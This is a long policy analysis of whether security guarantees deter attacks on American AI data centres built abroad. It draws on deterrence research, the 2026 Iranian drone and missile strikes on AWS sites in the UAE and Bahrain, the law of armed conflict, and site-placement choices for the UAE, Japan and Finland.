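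Fearon argues that both sides misread what crises can show. A government that thinks a guarantee is hollow will challenge it for a small prize and may back off when the patron turns out to be serious. A government that takes the guarantee seriously will challenge it only if it wants the prize badly, which makes it hard to dissuade once the crisis begins. Threats made during a crisis therefore tend to fail in the cases where they are most believable. Governments that the guarantee deters never start a crisis, so they don't appear in the data.

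If Fearon is right, the finding that alliances made no difference does not show that a treaty is useless to a host. *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar, 2006) builds both sides' strategic choices into its statistical model and finds that alliances do matter, along with nuclear weapons, trade, arms transfers and the balance of forces. Many of its results contradict earlier ones, and with so few cases, the choice of model can change the answer.

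All of this research concerns threats to whole countries. A case enters the Huth and Russett data only if an attacker makes a visible threat and a defender makes a visible counter-threat. A drone strike without warning or an intrusion that went undiscovered for months would not qualify.

### Promises and hardware

*Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) avoids some of Fearon's problem because it does not start from crises. It tests whether countries protected by a nuclear power suffered fewer attacks between 1950 and 2000, and whether stationing the protector's nuclear weapons on their soil helped. Formal alliances with nuclear states had a significant deterrent effect, but stationing the weapons did not increase it.

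*To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), the researchers' summary of their study, counts 23 foreign nuclear deployments from 1945 to 2000. Many hosts of nuclear weapons were never attacked, but neither were many countries without them, and the difference in how often the two groups were attacked was statistically negligible.

This is the most relevant statistical finding for a government that hopes American hardware will protect it. The UAE will have a great deal of hardware and no treaty, which is close to the reverse of the combination that worked. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear weapons can be used to retaliate and servers cannot, and because a patron may station weapons in the most endangered places, which would hide some of their benefit. But these limits don't obviously favour data centres. If bombers and warheads on an ally's soil did not add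 to deterrence, it would be surprising if data centres did.

### Do tripwires work?

Dan Reiter and Paul Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, argue that small forces do little to deter, and that larger ones work because they can change the outcome of a battle. Their main evidence is Korea. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the leader of North Korea, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said as many as 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September the North estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. The few hundred Americans left as a tripwire did not deter Stalin from approving the invasion in April 1950, though he stressed that it had to be over before the Americans could react.

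Stalin was wrong about the Americans, who sent an army within weeks. So a patron's willingness to fight does not protect an ally if the attacker expects to win before help arrives. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the troop withdrawal alone caused the war, but they reject the popular explanation that Stalin was responding to a January 1950 speech in which Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, seemed to leave South Korea outside America's defences. Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen.

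They also doubt that the garrison in West Berlin deterred a Soviet invasion. Archives opened since Schelling wrote indicate that neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev later planned to invade the city, so there may have been no attack to deter. Likewise, if nobody attacks the data centres in Germany or Japan over the next decade, that will not show that a guarantee protected them.

A data centre is easier to attack than Seoul in one respect, because the attacker doesn't have to capture anything. The attack can be over in minutes, before the patron can decide what to do. A small unit of soldiers at the gate would not change that, but equipment that can shoot down drones might.

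American deaths don't reliably lead to intervention either. After losing troops in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States withdrew its forces without a public backlash. By the end of October 1941, German submarines had attacked two American destroyers, killing 126 men, and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. The loss of some servers is therefore unlikely to bring the United States into a war by itself.

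Survey experiments summarised by Reiter and Poast have tested how the public reacts. Michael Tomz told people about a president who threatened to expel an invader and then did nothing. Respondents disapproved more if they had read that 20 Americans died in the first fighting. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found something similar in Britain, with a story about a prime minister, captured soldiers and the deaths of four pilots. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested forward-deployed troops directly in several scenarios and found that tripwire effects were small, absent or limited to some contexts.

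These experiments measure how the public judges a leader, which is only one thing an attacker would consider. They also vary the number of deaths, so they do not show how people would react if an attack destroyed American property but killed nobody. Leaders can also influence the reaction. Rachel Stein, who studied revenge and support for war, concluded that a vengeful public does not usually force a reluctant leader to fight, but that a leader who wants a war can use the public's desire for revenge. A president could describe the destruction of an Amazon data centre as an attack on America or as a commercial loss for the company and its insurers to handle.

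The most useful evidence would come from wargames and surveys about AI infrastructure itself. According to Gekker and colleagues, nobody has yet consolidated research on how adversaries would perceive different US postures. Wargames can give specific answers. In a 2016 RAND Corporation game, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours, which gave NATO planners a deadline. A game about data centres could have one team choose targets in a host country, then vary who owned the site, how many Americans worked there and what the patron had promised, to see which of these changed the team's choice.

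### A checklist for judging a commitment

1. Pick one attacker, one site and one kind of attack. A promise that would be credible against a Russian missile in Germany may be worth little against an anonymous intruder there.
2. Estimate what the attacker would gain, and add whatever it expects to lose by leaving the site alone. The addition could be large if the site trains frontier models.
3. List the responses that the patron could realistically order, and estimate the extra loss each would cause. If every one of them costs the attacker less than it gains, no promise will deter it, and the choice is between defending the site and not building it.
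4. Divide the gain by the loss, using ranges. If the gain is between 10 and 30 and the loss between 50 and 100, the threshold is anywhere from 10% to 60%. An adviser who offers a single figure is hiding a lot of uncertainty.
5. Ask what it would cost the patron's leader to break the promise. A treaty that the Senate has approved is costlier to ignore than a joint statement, and a future president may feel little attachment to either.
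6. Work out how quickly the patron could prove who did it, and whether it would act on evidence that it couldn't publish.
7. Check whether the patron has forces nearby that could stop this attack or answer it. The number of its troops in the country matters much less than whether they have the right equipment.
8. Find out what the attacker has actually been told. A secret plan may improve the response but cannot deter anyone, and a loud public promise may draw attention to how valuable the site is.
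9. Repeat the estimate from the host's side, and then from the company's. They may need more certainty than the attacker does, or less, and a commitment that satisfies one of them may not satisfy the others.

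## A worked case: the attacks on Gulf data centres in 2026

On 28 February 2026, US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against the Gulf states with drones and missiles, according to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). By the next day, Iranian drones had hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE. Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, calls this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

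### The strikes in March

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centres into regions. Each region has several availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power, cooling and networking, so that the region can keep running if it loses one. The UAE region has three.

Alkira's customer log, *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), shows that one UAE zone lost power on 1 March at 4:51 a.m. Pacific time, late afternoon in the Gulf. The Star's *Amazon's AWS reports power, connectivity issues in Bahrain, UAE amid Iran strikes* (2026) reported that Amazon at first said only that "objects" had struck the site and caused sparks and a fire. A second UAE zone then lost power.

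Amazon blamed drones about a day and a half after the first outage. According to its notices, which Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) copies, drones "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE, and another landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water used to put out fires caused further damage in some places. Most accounts date all three strikes to 1 March, but Amazon first logged trouble in Bahrain on the morning of 2 March, so the strike there may have come later.

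About 60 AWS services went down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Tom's Hardware lists Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, the ride and delivery app Careem and two payments firms among the customers that reported disruption. Amazon's backup arrangements are designed for zones failing one at a time, but the UAE region had lost two of its three.

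Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said it had targeted the Bahrain facility because Amazon ran US military workloads there. Amazon declined to comment. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said the US government keeps its more sensitive workloads in facilities on US soil, though the strikes may have affected some contractor data. Nobody has confirmed the IRGC's explanation, and it doesn't fit the damage very well. The explanation concerned the Bahrain facility, which the drone landed near, but both direct hits were in the UAE.

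### The list, the video and the second attack on Bahrain

In March the IRGC named 18 companies as potential targets. Seventeen were American, including Google, Meta and Apple, and the other was G42, the Emirati company that leads the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, according to UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on data centers and cables*. CSIS counted 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE on Iran's target list that month, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026).

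On 2 April the IRGC said it had hit an Amazon cloud centre in Bahrain, one of seven American and Israeli-linked targets, in retaliation for assassinations (Ynet, *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*). Bahrain's government reported a fire there after an Iranian attack and said civil defence crews were putting it out (UNN, *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*). Amazon has since confirmed that it lost a second Bahrain zone in April and that the whole region then became unavailable. The attack and the damage are therefore well established, but the claim that the centre was destroyed comes from the IRGC.

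The next day an IRGC general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, published a video with satellite images of Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Its planned capacity is one gigawatt and its cost about $30 billion. Zolfaghari threatened that Iran would strike the site if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants.

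### The claims of July

The fighting eased in April, and in June the two sides signed a 14-point ceasefire agreement. The agreement broke down after Iran fired on tankers it accused of breaching the terms. By 21 July the United States and Iran had been fighting for ten days in a row, according to *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026).

That day the IRGC said that its cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, in response to an American attack on the unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin. NDTV's *Iran Claims It Attacked Amazon Data Centre In Bahrain* reported a similar, later IRGC claim about an Amazon "intelligence data centre" in Bahrain. Neither Amazon nor Bahrain had commented on either claim when the reports came out.

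These claims are hard to check from outside because the Bahrain region had been offline since April, so a hit in July would not have caused a new outage for customers to notice. In its later account of the damage in Bahrain, Amazon mentions only March and April. The July missiles may have missed or hit buildings that were already out of use.

### What Amazon could not recover

On 30 April Amazon said that restoring both regions would take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). On 15 September it gave up trying to restore access to anything held only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the three UAE zones (Reuters in The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*).

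Most customers avoided permanent data loss. After the first strikes, Amazon urged customers to move their data, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the second zone failed in April. The rest had to rely on backups elsewhere, if they had them. In May, the database company MongoDB told its customers that data held only in Bahrain could not be recovered (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026). Amazon has not published how much data it lost or who owned it.

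Amazon is replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Sentivel's outage tracker, *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, still showed both regions in major outage in November, more than eight months after the first strike. Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, but Amazon's later notices contradict this.

### The threats since October

Mohsen Rezaei, who became secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council in August, has made most of the recent threats. On 12 October Iranian state television carried his warning that Iran would target American technology assets, including AI sites, if it were attacked again (Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026)). He also said that month that Tehran had not yet picked out particular data centres or cables, according to a Vietnamese report, Báo Mới's *Hạ tầng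 số hơn 2.000 tỷ USD của Mỹ*.

In October, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority", according to the business news service EnterpriseAM. It was meant to punish governments, funds and firms that gave money, land or energy to AI companies aiding attacks on Iran. This is the coercion of hosts described earlier, backed by the threat of force.

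On 30 November Rezaei told CNN that if Trump restarted the war, Iran would attack the data centres that American companies were building in the region. He predicted an economic crisis in the United States worse than that of 1929. The interview, carried in WSVN's *Iran's top security official vows to inflict 'economic crisis'*, includes no evidence for the prediction, and most AI computing is in the United States anyway. IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'* notes that he named no site and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack.

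There is still no settlement. Iran has set seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, including an end to the American blockade, and the United States still occasionally strikes Iranian targets. Washington calls these strikes limited or defensive, while Rezaei says the blockade is already war. CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes* found no report of an attack linked to his new threat. TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad*, a recap dated 3 December, mentions no newer strike on a data centre.

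Iran's attacks have not stopped construction so far. Work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, EnterpriseAM reported in October, with some delays from the closure of the strait. Stargate UAE was due to deliver its first 200 megawatts before the end of the year, although the UAE is considering spreading the rest of the campus across the country. In September Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030. But Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centres in the region, said the boards of several international developers had become warier of further commitments. New commitments are a better guide to investors' confidence than projects already under way, which are expensive to stop, and the evidence on new commitments is mixed.

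### Did deterrence fail?

On the simplest reading, extended deterrence failed. The US Navy's Fifth Fleet has its headquarters in Bahrain, and a 2023 agreement requires the two governments to meet at senior level to work out a response if someone attacks either of them. The UAE had Biden's statement about its territorial defence. Iran attacked data centres in both countries, and it hit Bahrain again in April after a month of American bombing.

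But as far as the public record shows, Washington had never told Iran how it would respond to an attack on a commercial data centre, so no specific threat failed. Nor did Iran single out the Amazon sites at first, since the same retaliation also struck airports, ports and residential areas. The failure was in deterring attacks on Gulf states in general.

The United States had also carried out much of what it could threaten before Iran launched the drones. By 1 March Iran had lost its supreme leader and could expect more bombing whether or not it attacked Amazon's data centres, so even a well-worded guarantee might have added very little deterrence.

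In July, Trump vowed to make Iran pay "many times over" for the deaths of three American soldiers in Jordan and Iraq. That fits the argument that soldiers' deaths put more pressure on a president than damage to servers does.

### What the case says about peacetime

Amazon opened its Bahrain cloud region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, and there is no public record of an Iranian strike on either before 2026. In June 2025, after American bombers hit Iran's nuclear sites, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, but not at the cloud regions. Extended deterrence may have protected them in those years, or Iran may have had no interest in attacking them. Fearon's argument about missing crises suggests that the absence of strikes cannot show which explanation is right.

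The war is an even weaker guide to China or Russia. If China considered a missile strike on a data centre in Japan, it would have to weigh starting a war with the United States, a consequence that Iran no longer faced. Japan also has a mutual defence treaty, which neither Bahrain nor the UAE has.

There is no sign that anyone trained frontier models in Amazon's Gulf data centres, so the case offers almost no evidence about how a rival would act if it wanted to stop an ally's frontier project.

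The Gulf attacks are much better evidence about the effects of a patron's own wars. The UAE and Bahrain lost services and data in a conflict that began with an American and Israeli attack, and the danger to their data centres now depends partly on whether the United States attacks Iran again. A host that expects its patron to fight a neighbour should assume that data centres will be targets, whatever the patron has promised. For a host far from any likely American war, the Gulf attacks are rather weak evidence about whether a guarantee would hold.

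### Why Stargate UAE is still standing

Some readers will see a partial success for deterrence, because Iran hit cheaper commercial sites and spared Stargate UAE, whose loss would have hurt most. Events in July offer some support for this view. The United States had just struck a nuclear power plant, which is close to the condition in Zolfaghari's video, and Iran said it had responded by hitting Amazon in Bahrain. This is roughly what Iran would do if it feared a much harsher response to the loss of Stargate UAE.

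There are at least three other explanations. One is that Iran thought its condition had not been met, because Darkhovin was unfinished and supplied no electricity. Another is that Iran left the campus unharmed so that it could keep using the threat of an attack to deter American strikes on its power plants.

The site may also have been a poor target because it was under construction for most of the year, and concrete is cheaper to replace than racks of AI chips.

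Or Iran may have tried and failed. Stephen's *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* notes that Gulf air defences have intercepted many threats, and the public would not necessarily learn where an intercepted drone was heading.

None of these explanations has enough evidence to rule out the others, so a planner should not count Stargate UAE as a success for American deterrence. Renewed fighting after the chips are running would be a better test, because the site would then be worth far more to destroy. If it still went unhit after the United States had bombed working power plants, and the UAE was not simply shooting the drones down, fear of American retaliation would become a much more plausible explanation.

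## Judging whether a site abroad invites attack or deters it

A government that wants an American AI campus has to decide whether the site will make its country safer or give an enemy a new reason to attack, before it can see whether Stargate UAE survives another round of fighting. That depends on whether the site raises the chance of American retaliation more than it raises the attacker's gain.

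### The weak link

A rival that wanted to cripple American AI would do the most damage by hitting the big clusters in Texas or Indiana, but a missile strike there would mean war with the United States. The Modern War Institute article predicts that both superpowers will keep most of their data centres at home, where they have some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. The same chips placed abroad lack that protection, because an attacker has better reason to hope that Washington will not respond to their loss.

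The attacker may also have aims that have little to do with AI. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, the strikes on data centres fitted Iran's aim of restoring deterrence by hurting America's Gulf allies, using up their air defence stocks and imposing economic costs on its enemies. Hitting a warehouse of ordinary servers would have achieved this almost as well.

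Some critics blame the Gulf states' alignment with the United States for the attacks. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* notes that the UAE had the closest ties to Washington and Israel, and that Iran attacked it more fiercely than Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait. G42 is the clearest corporate example. In 2024 Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion stake in the company, in a deal that pushed it to unwind its ties with China's Huawei, according to War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025). Two years later G42 was on the IRGC's list of potential targets, alongside the American technology giants. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* also traces the strikes to the Gulf's choice of America over China.

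The evidence on whether data centres abroad invite attack or deter it is mixed. The UAE also had unusually close security ties with Israel, so nobody can say how much the data centres added to its risk of attack. Qatar kept some distance from Washington, but Iranian strikes still halted gas production at Ras Laffan. CSIS cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a long war could shrink the economies of Qatar and Kuwait by up to 14% each, compared with about 5% for the UAE.

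### The patron's stake

Until the war, many in the Gulf argued that Washington would have to defend the region if Google, Microsoft and OpenAI depended on it. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI "the mother of all insurance policies" in a Semafor report published shortly before the fighting began. Semafor described the idea as untested and said Qatar and Saudi Arabia had probably won their 2025 security agreements through ordinary lobbying.

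The argument that a site deters attack is stronger if the United States and the host country depend on each other. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes a future in which Washington needs the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf needs American technology to diversify its economies. War on the Rocks suggests that American-backed data centres are taking over some of the signalling that military bases used to do, as the United States closes military sites in the Middle East.

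The attack on Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil processing plant in September 2019 is a useful test of whether economic importance brings protection. The plant mattered more to the world economy than any single data centre does now. Drones and cruise missiles hit it and cut Saudi oil output by about half. The United States blamed Iran, sent troops and air defences to Saudi Arabia and added sanctions, but did not bomb Iran.

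Kuwait did better in 1987, during the Iran–Iraq war, when it put eleven of its tankers under the American flag and the US Navy escorted them. After a missile hit one of them, the *Sea Isle City*, Washington blamed Iran and destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. A data centre cannot change its flag, but if the two cases are any guide, a public decision by the US government to take responsibility for property matters more than the property's value.

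In CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, Emily Harding proposes that the US government announce that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States, without listing the companies, and respond to the first test with decisive force. This would probably raise the chance of retaliation, even for attacks in countries that have no defence treaty with the United States. But a company could then commit the United States to a war by choosing where to build, and an attacker could begin with a minor company to see whether the promise covered it.

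A rival's own interests might protect a site too. Both Chinese and American firms have built data centres in Johor, so cutting the area off would hurt Chinese companies. But Iran attacked the UAE, which had been one of its largest trading partners before the war. American policy also tends to remove this kind of protection. When G42 dropped Huawei, China lost a reason to care whether G42's buildings survived, though there is no evidence that Beijing would have restrained Iran to protect them.

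### Two targets, one calculation

The credibility threshold introduced earlier is the attacker's gain divided by its loss if the patron retaliates. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rival would lose 100 if the patron retaliated, and that it is considering an attack on a cluster in the United States or a site abroad.

| Target | Attacker's gain | Lowest p that deters | Chance of retaliation (p) | What the attacker expects |
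|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cluster in the United States | 15 | 15% | 90% | −75 |
| Small site abroad | 5 | 5% | 8% | −3 |
| The site abroad after a large expansion | 15 | 15% | 12% | +3 |
| The same expansion, plus a defence treaty | 15 | 15% | 20% | −5 |
| The same expansion, no treaty, but the rival would lose 8 of its own | 7 | 7% | 12% | −5 |

The small site is barely safe. The expansion gives the patron more to lose and raises the chance of retaliation from 8% to 12%, but it also triples the attacker's gain, which makes an attack worthwhile. More hosting protects the host only when the chance of retaliation rises faster than the chance needed to deter an attack.

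With a loss of 100, p must rise by one percentage point for each extra point of gain to keep the attacker deterred. If the attacker fears nothing worse than sanctions, with a loss of 20, p must rise by five. A host whose patron would only impose sanctions therefore has much more reason to worry about expansion than one whose patron might go to war.

A site can come to invite attack even if the guarantee protecting it stays the same. Its owner may triple the number of chips there in two years, so a government that judged the site safe when it signed has to repeat the estimate whenever the site grows or takes on more important work.

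The patron and the host should also each compare the site with a different alternative. The patron could usually build the same cluster at home, where almost nobody would dare to attack it. The host would otherwise have no cluster, but an enemy could still attack its ports, its power stations and perhaps an American base there.

### What changes the chance of retaliation

A treaty probably does the most, if Fuhrmann and Sechser's findings about nuclear alliances carry over to data centres.

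A nearby American base lets the United States respond quickly with aircraft and interceptors. It also attracts fire, and it can make it unclear what an attacker meant to hit. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* could not establish whether the drone that damaged Amazon's facility in Bahrain narrowly missed it or had some other target nearby. If an attacker says it was aiming at the base, it is harder for a president to treat the data centre as the reason to retaliate.

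A finished data centre has few American staff whose deaths would push a president to retaliate. A building site has many more people, but in the Gulf most construction workers come from South Asia, so a strike that killed dozens of them would cause more anger in Delhi or Dhaka than in Washington.

Military work at a site helps deter attack but also invites it. If the servers are helping American forces in the field, an attack on them is close to an attack on those forces, so retaliation becomes more likely. But the attacker also gains more from destroying them, and may have a legal justification for doing so.

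### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects and permits attacks on military objectives. Under the test Just Security describes, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The test comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, but the test applies to them as customary law.

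Whether a data centre counts as a military target depends mostly on what its servers are doing now or will do soon. A site that stores current intelligence or runs targeting software would count. Backup copies elsewhere would not restore its protection, although they would reduce the advantage of destroying it. Amazon's cloud contract with the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a target, and a site does not remain a target just because it once trained a model that the military now uses elsewhere.

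An attacker in doubt must presume the site is civilian, and must determine whether it is a military target before firing. Iranian state television said the IRGC had struck the Gulf sites to identify their role in supporting the enemy's military, which is not a lawful reason for a strike.

CSIS's article on the cost of the war states that the Amazon infrastructure serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for American operations. Just Security found no public information that the struck sites did any military work, and *Clouds of war* (2026), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports the same. The Pentagon normally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises. The CSIS claim remains unconfirmed, but an exception to that rule is possible, and outsiders cannot easily identify a cloud company's customers.

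If military and civilian work share a building, the whole building becomes a military objective. The rule of proportionality still forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers inside counts as part of that harm. The United States and Israel hold that it does not when the building cannot be divided, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that it does.

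The American position is awkward for American companies, because an enemy that adopted it could destroy a hall containing a few racks of Pentagon servers and thousands belonging to banks without counting the banks' servers in the comparison.

Under either view, foreseeable harm to people outside the building counts. An attacker must consider patients who would die if the loss of a data centre disabled a hospital's systems, but it need not consider people being unable to open a banking app. Some of the harm may be hard to see from outside, as Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) warns, citing the 2021 fire at a French company's data centre in Strasbourg that took down more than 3.6 million web pages.

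According to UNIDIR, hosting data centres could make a neutral country a target. Cloud customers can run their work almost anywhere, so one side in a war may run its military software in a neutral state under a contract that state has never seen, and the other side may feel compelled to strike it there.

A site's legal status does not settle whether a patron should respond to an attack on it. A first strike on a host that is at peace normally breaks the ban on the use of force, whatever the servers were used for, and a treaty ally could still ask for help. But proof that the site did military work would give reluctant allies an excuse to stay out.

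Governments can avoid much of this by keeping military work out of commercial buildings abroad. Just Security describes two examples: South Korea's separate defence data centre, which kept civilian services out of harm when North Korea attacked it in 2017, and the self-contained units that Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If separation is impossible, a military can at least avoid sharing a building with banks and health services. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls shared workloads a liability rather than an efficiency. Separation affects an attacker's decision only if the attacker believes the work is separate, so the patron would have to announce the policy and perhaps let the host check that it is followed.

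### Dependence and the case for allies

Brookings warns that building abroad could give the United States new things to defend. It compares this to Taiwan, whose importance in chip manufacturing has become part of the argument for defending the island. Brookings thinks AI computing is unlikely to become that concentrated. But if training clusters that are slow to replace were gathered in a few foreign countries, companies' building plans could lead Washington into new security commitments.

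The host could also use the site as leverage in a dispute, and its courts or intelligence services might have legal powers to demand data. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares this dependence on the host to flying from another nation's airfield. Uzbekistan ordered American forces out of its Karshi-Khanabad air base in 2005, after Washington criticised its government for shooting protesters.

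Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that the United States should build with a wide group of democracies, because electricity supply and local politics limit what it can build at home, some foreign customers will need computing in their own countries, and dispersed sites are harder to knock out than a single cluster. They would work with the Gulf states but not rely on them, partly because of Iran and partly because the region has limited electricity. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

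*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and offering other partners computing below that level. It names Britain and Australia as trusted partners for frontier work. It also supports continued building with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in compute.

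The papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Brookings does not oppose foreign sites. But the Carnegie paper also tries to persuade allies to host, and some of the benefits it describes are what Brookings fears. It says hosting would let allies tax, inspect and regulate AI companies, and that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of world compute could do real damage by threatening to take it offline. An ally would probably use that power more gently than Uzbekistan did, but it might be tempted to use it in a trade dispute.

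Spreading data centres across countries adds resilience only if work can move between sites. Ten data centres in ten countries are safer than one if each can take over work from the others, but if all ten are running at full capacity, losing any of them means losing its work.

### Deciding what to place where

1. **Sort the work.** There is rarely a technical reason to do training or large-scale research in a dangerous place. Model weights are easy to copy. Destroying one copy therefore costs the owner little, while stealing one may cost it the model, and the decision about weights should depend on security against theft more than on missiles. Inference has the best case for being near its users, although people disagree about how much nearness matters. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, puts the round trip from the Gulf to South Asia at 25 to 40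 milliseconds, against 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that such delays hardly matter for most AI uses today but will matter more for things like live translation and industrial robots.

2. **Estimate the time to rebuild, starting with the slowest part.** This may be the power equipment. Waits for large transformers average more than two years in North America and can reach five. An owner with spare transformers in storage has a much less fragile site than one with the same chips and no spares.

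3. **Ask where the work would go the next morning.** If the owner could move it to spare capacity at home within weeks, the site is useful but expendable. Otherwise the patron may one day have to choose between fighting for the site and falling behind. It can avoid that choice by limiting what goes abroad to what it could absorb at home, and by reviewing the limit as both grow.

4. **Judge the host's exposure.** Which enemies can reach the site, and with what? Would they pay for it under a treaty? Is the patron likely to start a war nearby? The host's own laws, and its record of using foreign companies as leverage, belong here too.

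5. **Place the work, and record what would reopen the decision.** A large expansion, a newer generation of models or a military customer should each do so.

A site is dangerous if it scores badly on both steps 3 and 4. High exposure is tolerable if the work can be moved elsewhere, and work that can't be moved may be safe enough in a well-protected country.

### The UAE, Japan and Finland

The UAE is the most exposed of the three because it has no defence treaty and Iran is close enough to reach it with cheap drones. Soliman thinks protecting its data centres is feasible, since Gulf defences stopped about 93% of Iranian ballistic missiles and 95% of drones up to 6 May, but 403 missiles and drones still hit something.

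The UAE is a reasonable place for inference serving the Gulf, South Asia and East Africa, using models a little behind the frontier. It is a poor place for frontier training that could not restart quickly in the United States, or for American military work in commercial halls. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts fit within those limits, but a five-gigawatt campus used mainly for training would not. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that the UAE is considering smaller, scattered sites. These would suit inference better than training, because large training runs work best with the chips close together. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that each extra site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling.

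Companies will not necessarily observe these limits on their own. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, returns on a UAE data centre are 1.7% lower than in the United States with a short war and 7.8% lower with a long one. A company could accept either reduction for quick access to electricity, so a patron that wants to keep frontier training out of the Gulf would have to write that into its export rules.

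Japan has a mutual defence treaty with the United States and hosts more than 50,000 American troops. In peacetime a Chinese or North Korean missile strike on a data centre near Tokyo is very unlikely, because it would risk war with the United States. A strike would be more likely in a war over Taiwan. If American forces fought from bases in Japan, China might already be striking those bases, and hitting a data centre as well would add little to the risk it was already taking. Japan is therefore a good place for inference and, with strong protection against theft, for current model weights. It could also host some frontier training, provided that the United States does not count on that cluster during a war in the Pacific, when it would need compute most. Phillips-Robins and colleagues do not include Japan among their ten countries, so step 2 would need its own research.

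Finland, a NATO member since 2023, is the most attractive of the three for training. It is cold and has plenty of wind power, and its relatively fast permitting puts it near the top of the same model. An open Russian attack would trigger Article 5. Russia could more plausibly use deniable sabotage, which the Modern War Institute article predicts will threaten northern data centres, including those in Lapland. In December 2024 a power cable between Finland and Estonia failed, and Finnish police suspected that the tanker *Eagle S* had dragged its anchor across it. A Finnish court dismissed the case in 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. Even inside NATO, that kind of attack is unlikely to be punished.

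Training can tolerate some kinds of disruption better than inference can. If its undersea data cables are cut, a cluster that already has its training data and still has electricity can keep working for a while, whereas customers abroad would lose service at once. A developer in Finland would do well to choose a site away from the Russian border with its own backup power, save copies of the model outside the country during training, and accept that it may lose a few weeks' work to an unexplained accident.

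## Negotiating computing in exchange for security conditions

Most advanced AI chips are American designs, so Washington can block their export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) holds this power and decides which buyers need an export licence. In the Gulf, Washington has allowed chip exports in return for the host country accepting conditions on who runs the chips, who may use them and what ties the host keeps with China.

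### How the UAE got its terms

The bargain started with Microsoft's purchase of a stake in G42 in 2024. According to War on the Rocks, the deal also brought an American board seat, deeper audits and G42's use of Microsoft's cloud system as its operating platform. The US licence for chips at a Microsoft-run site in the UAE limited building access for staff from embargoed countries or blacklisted organisations.

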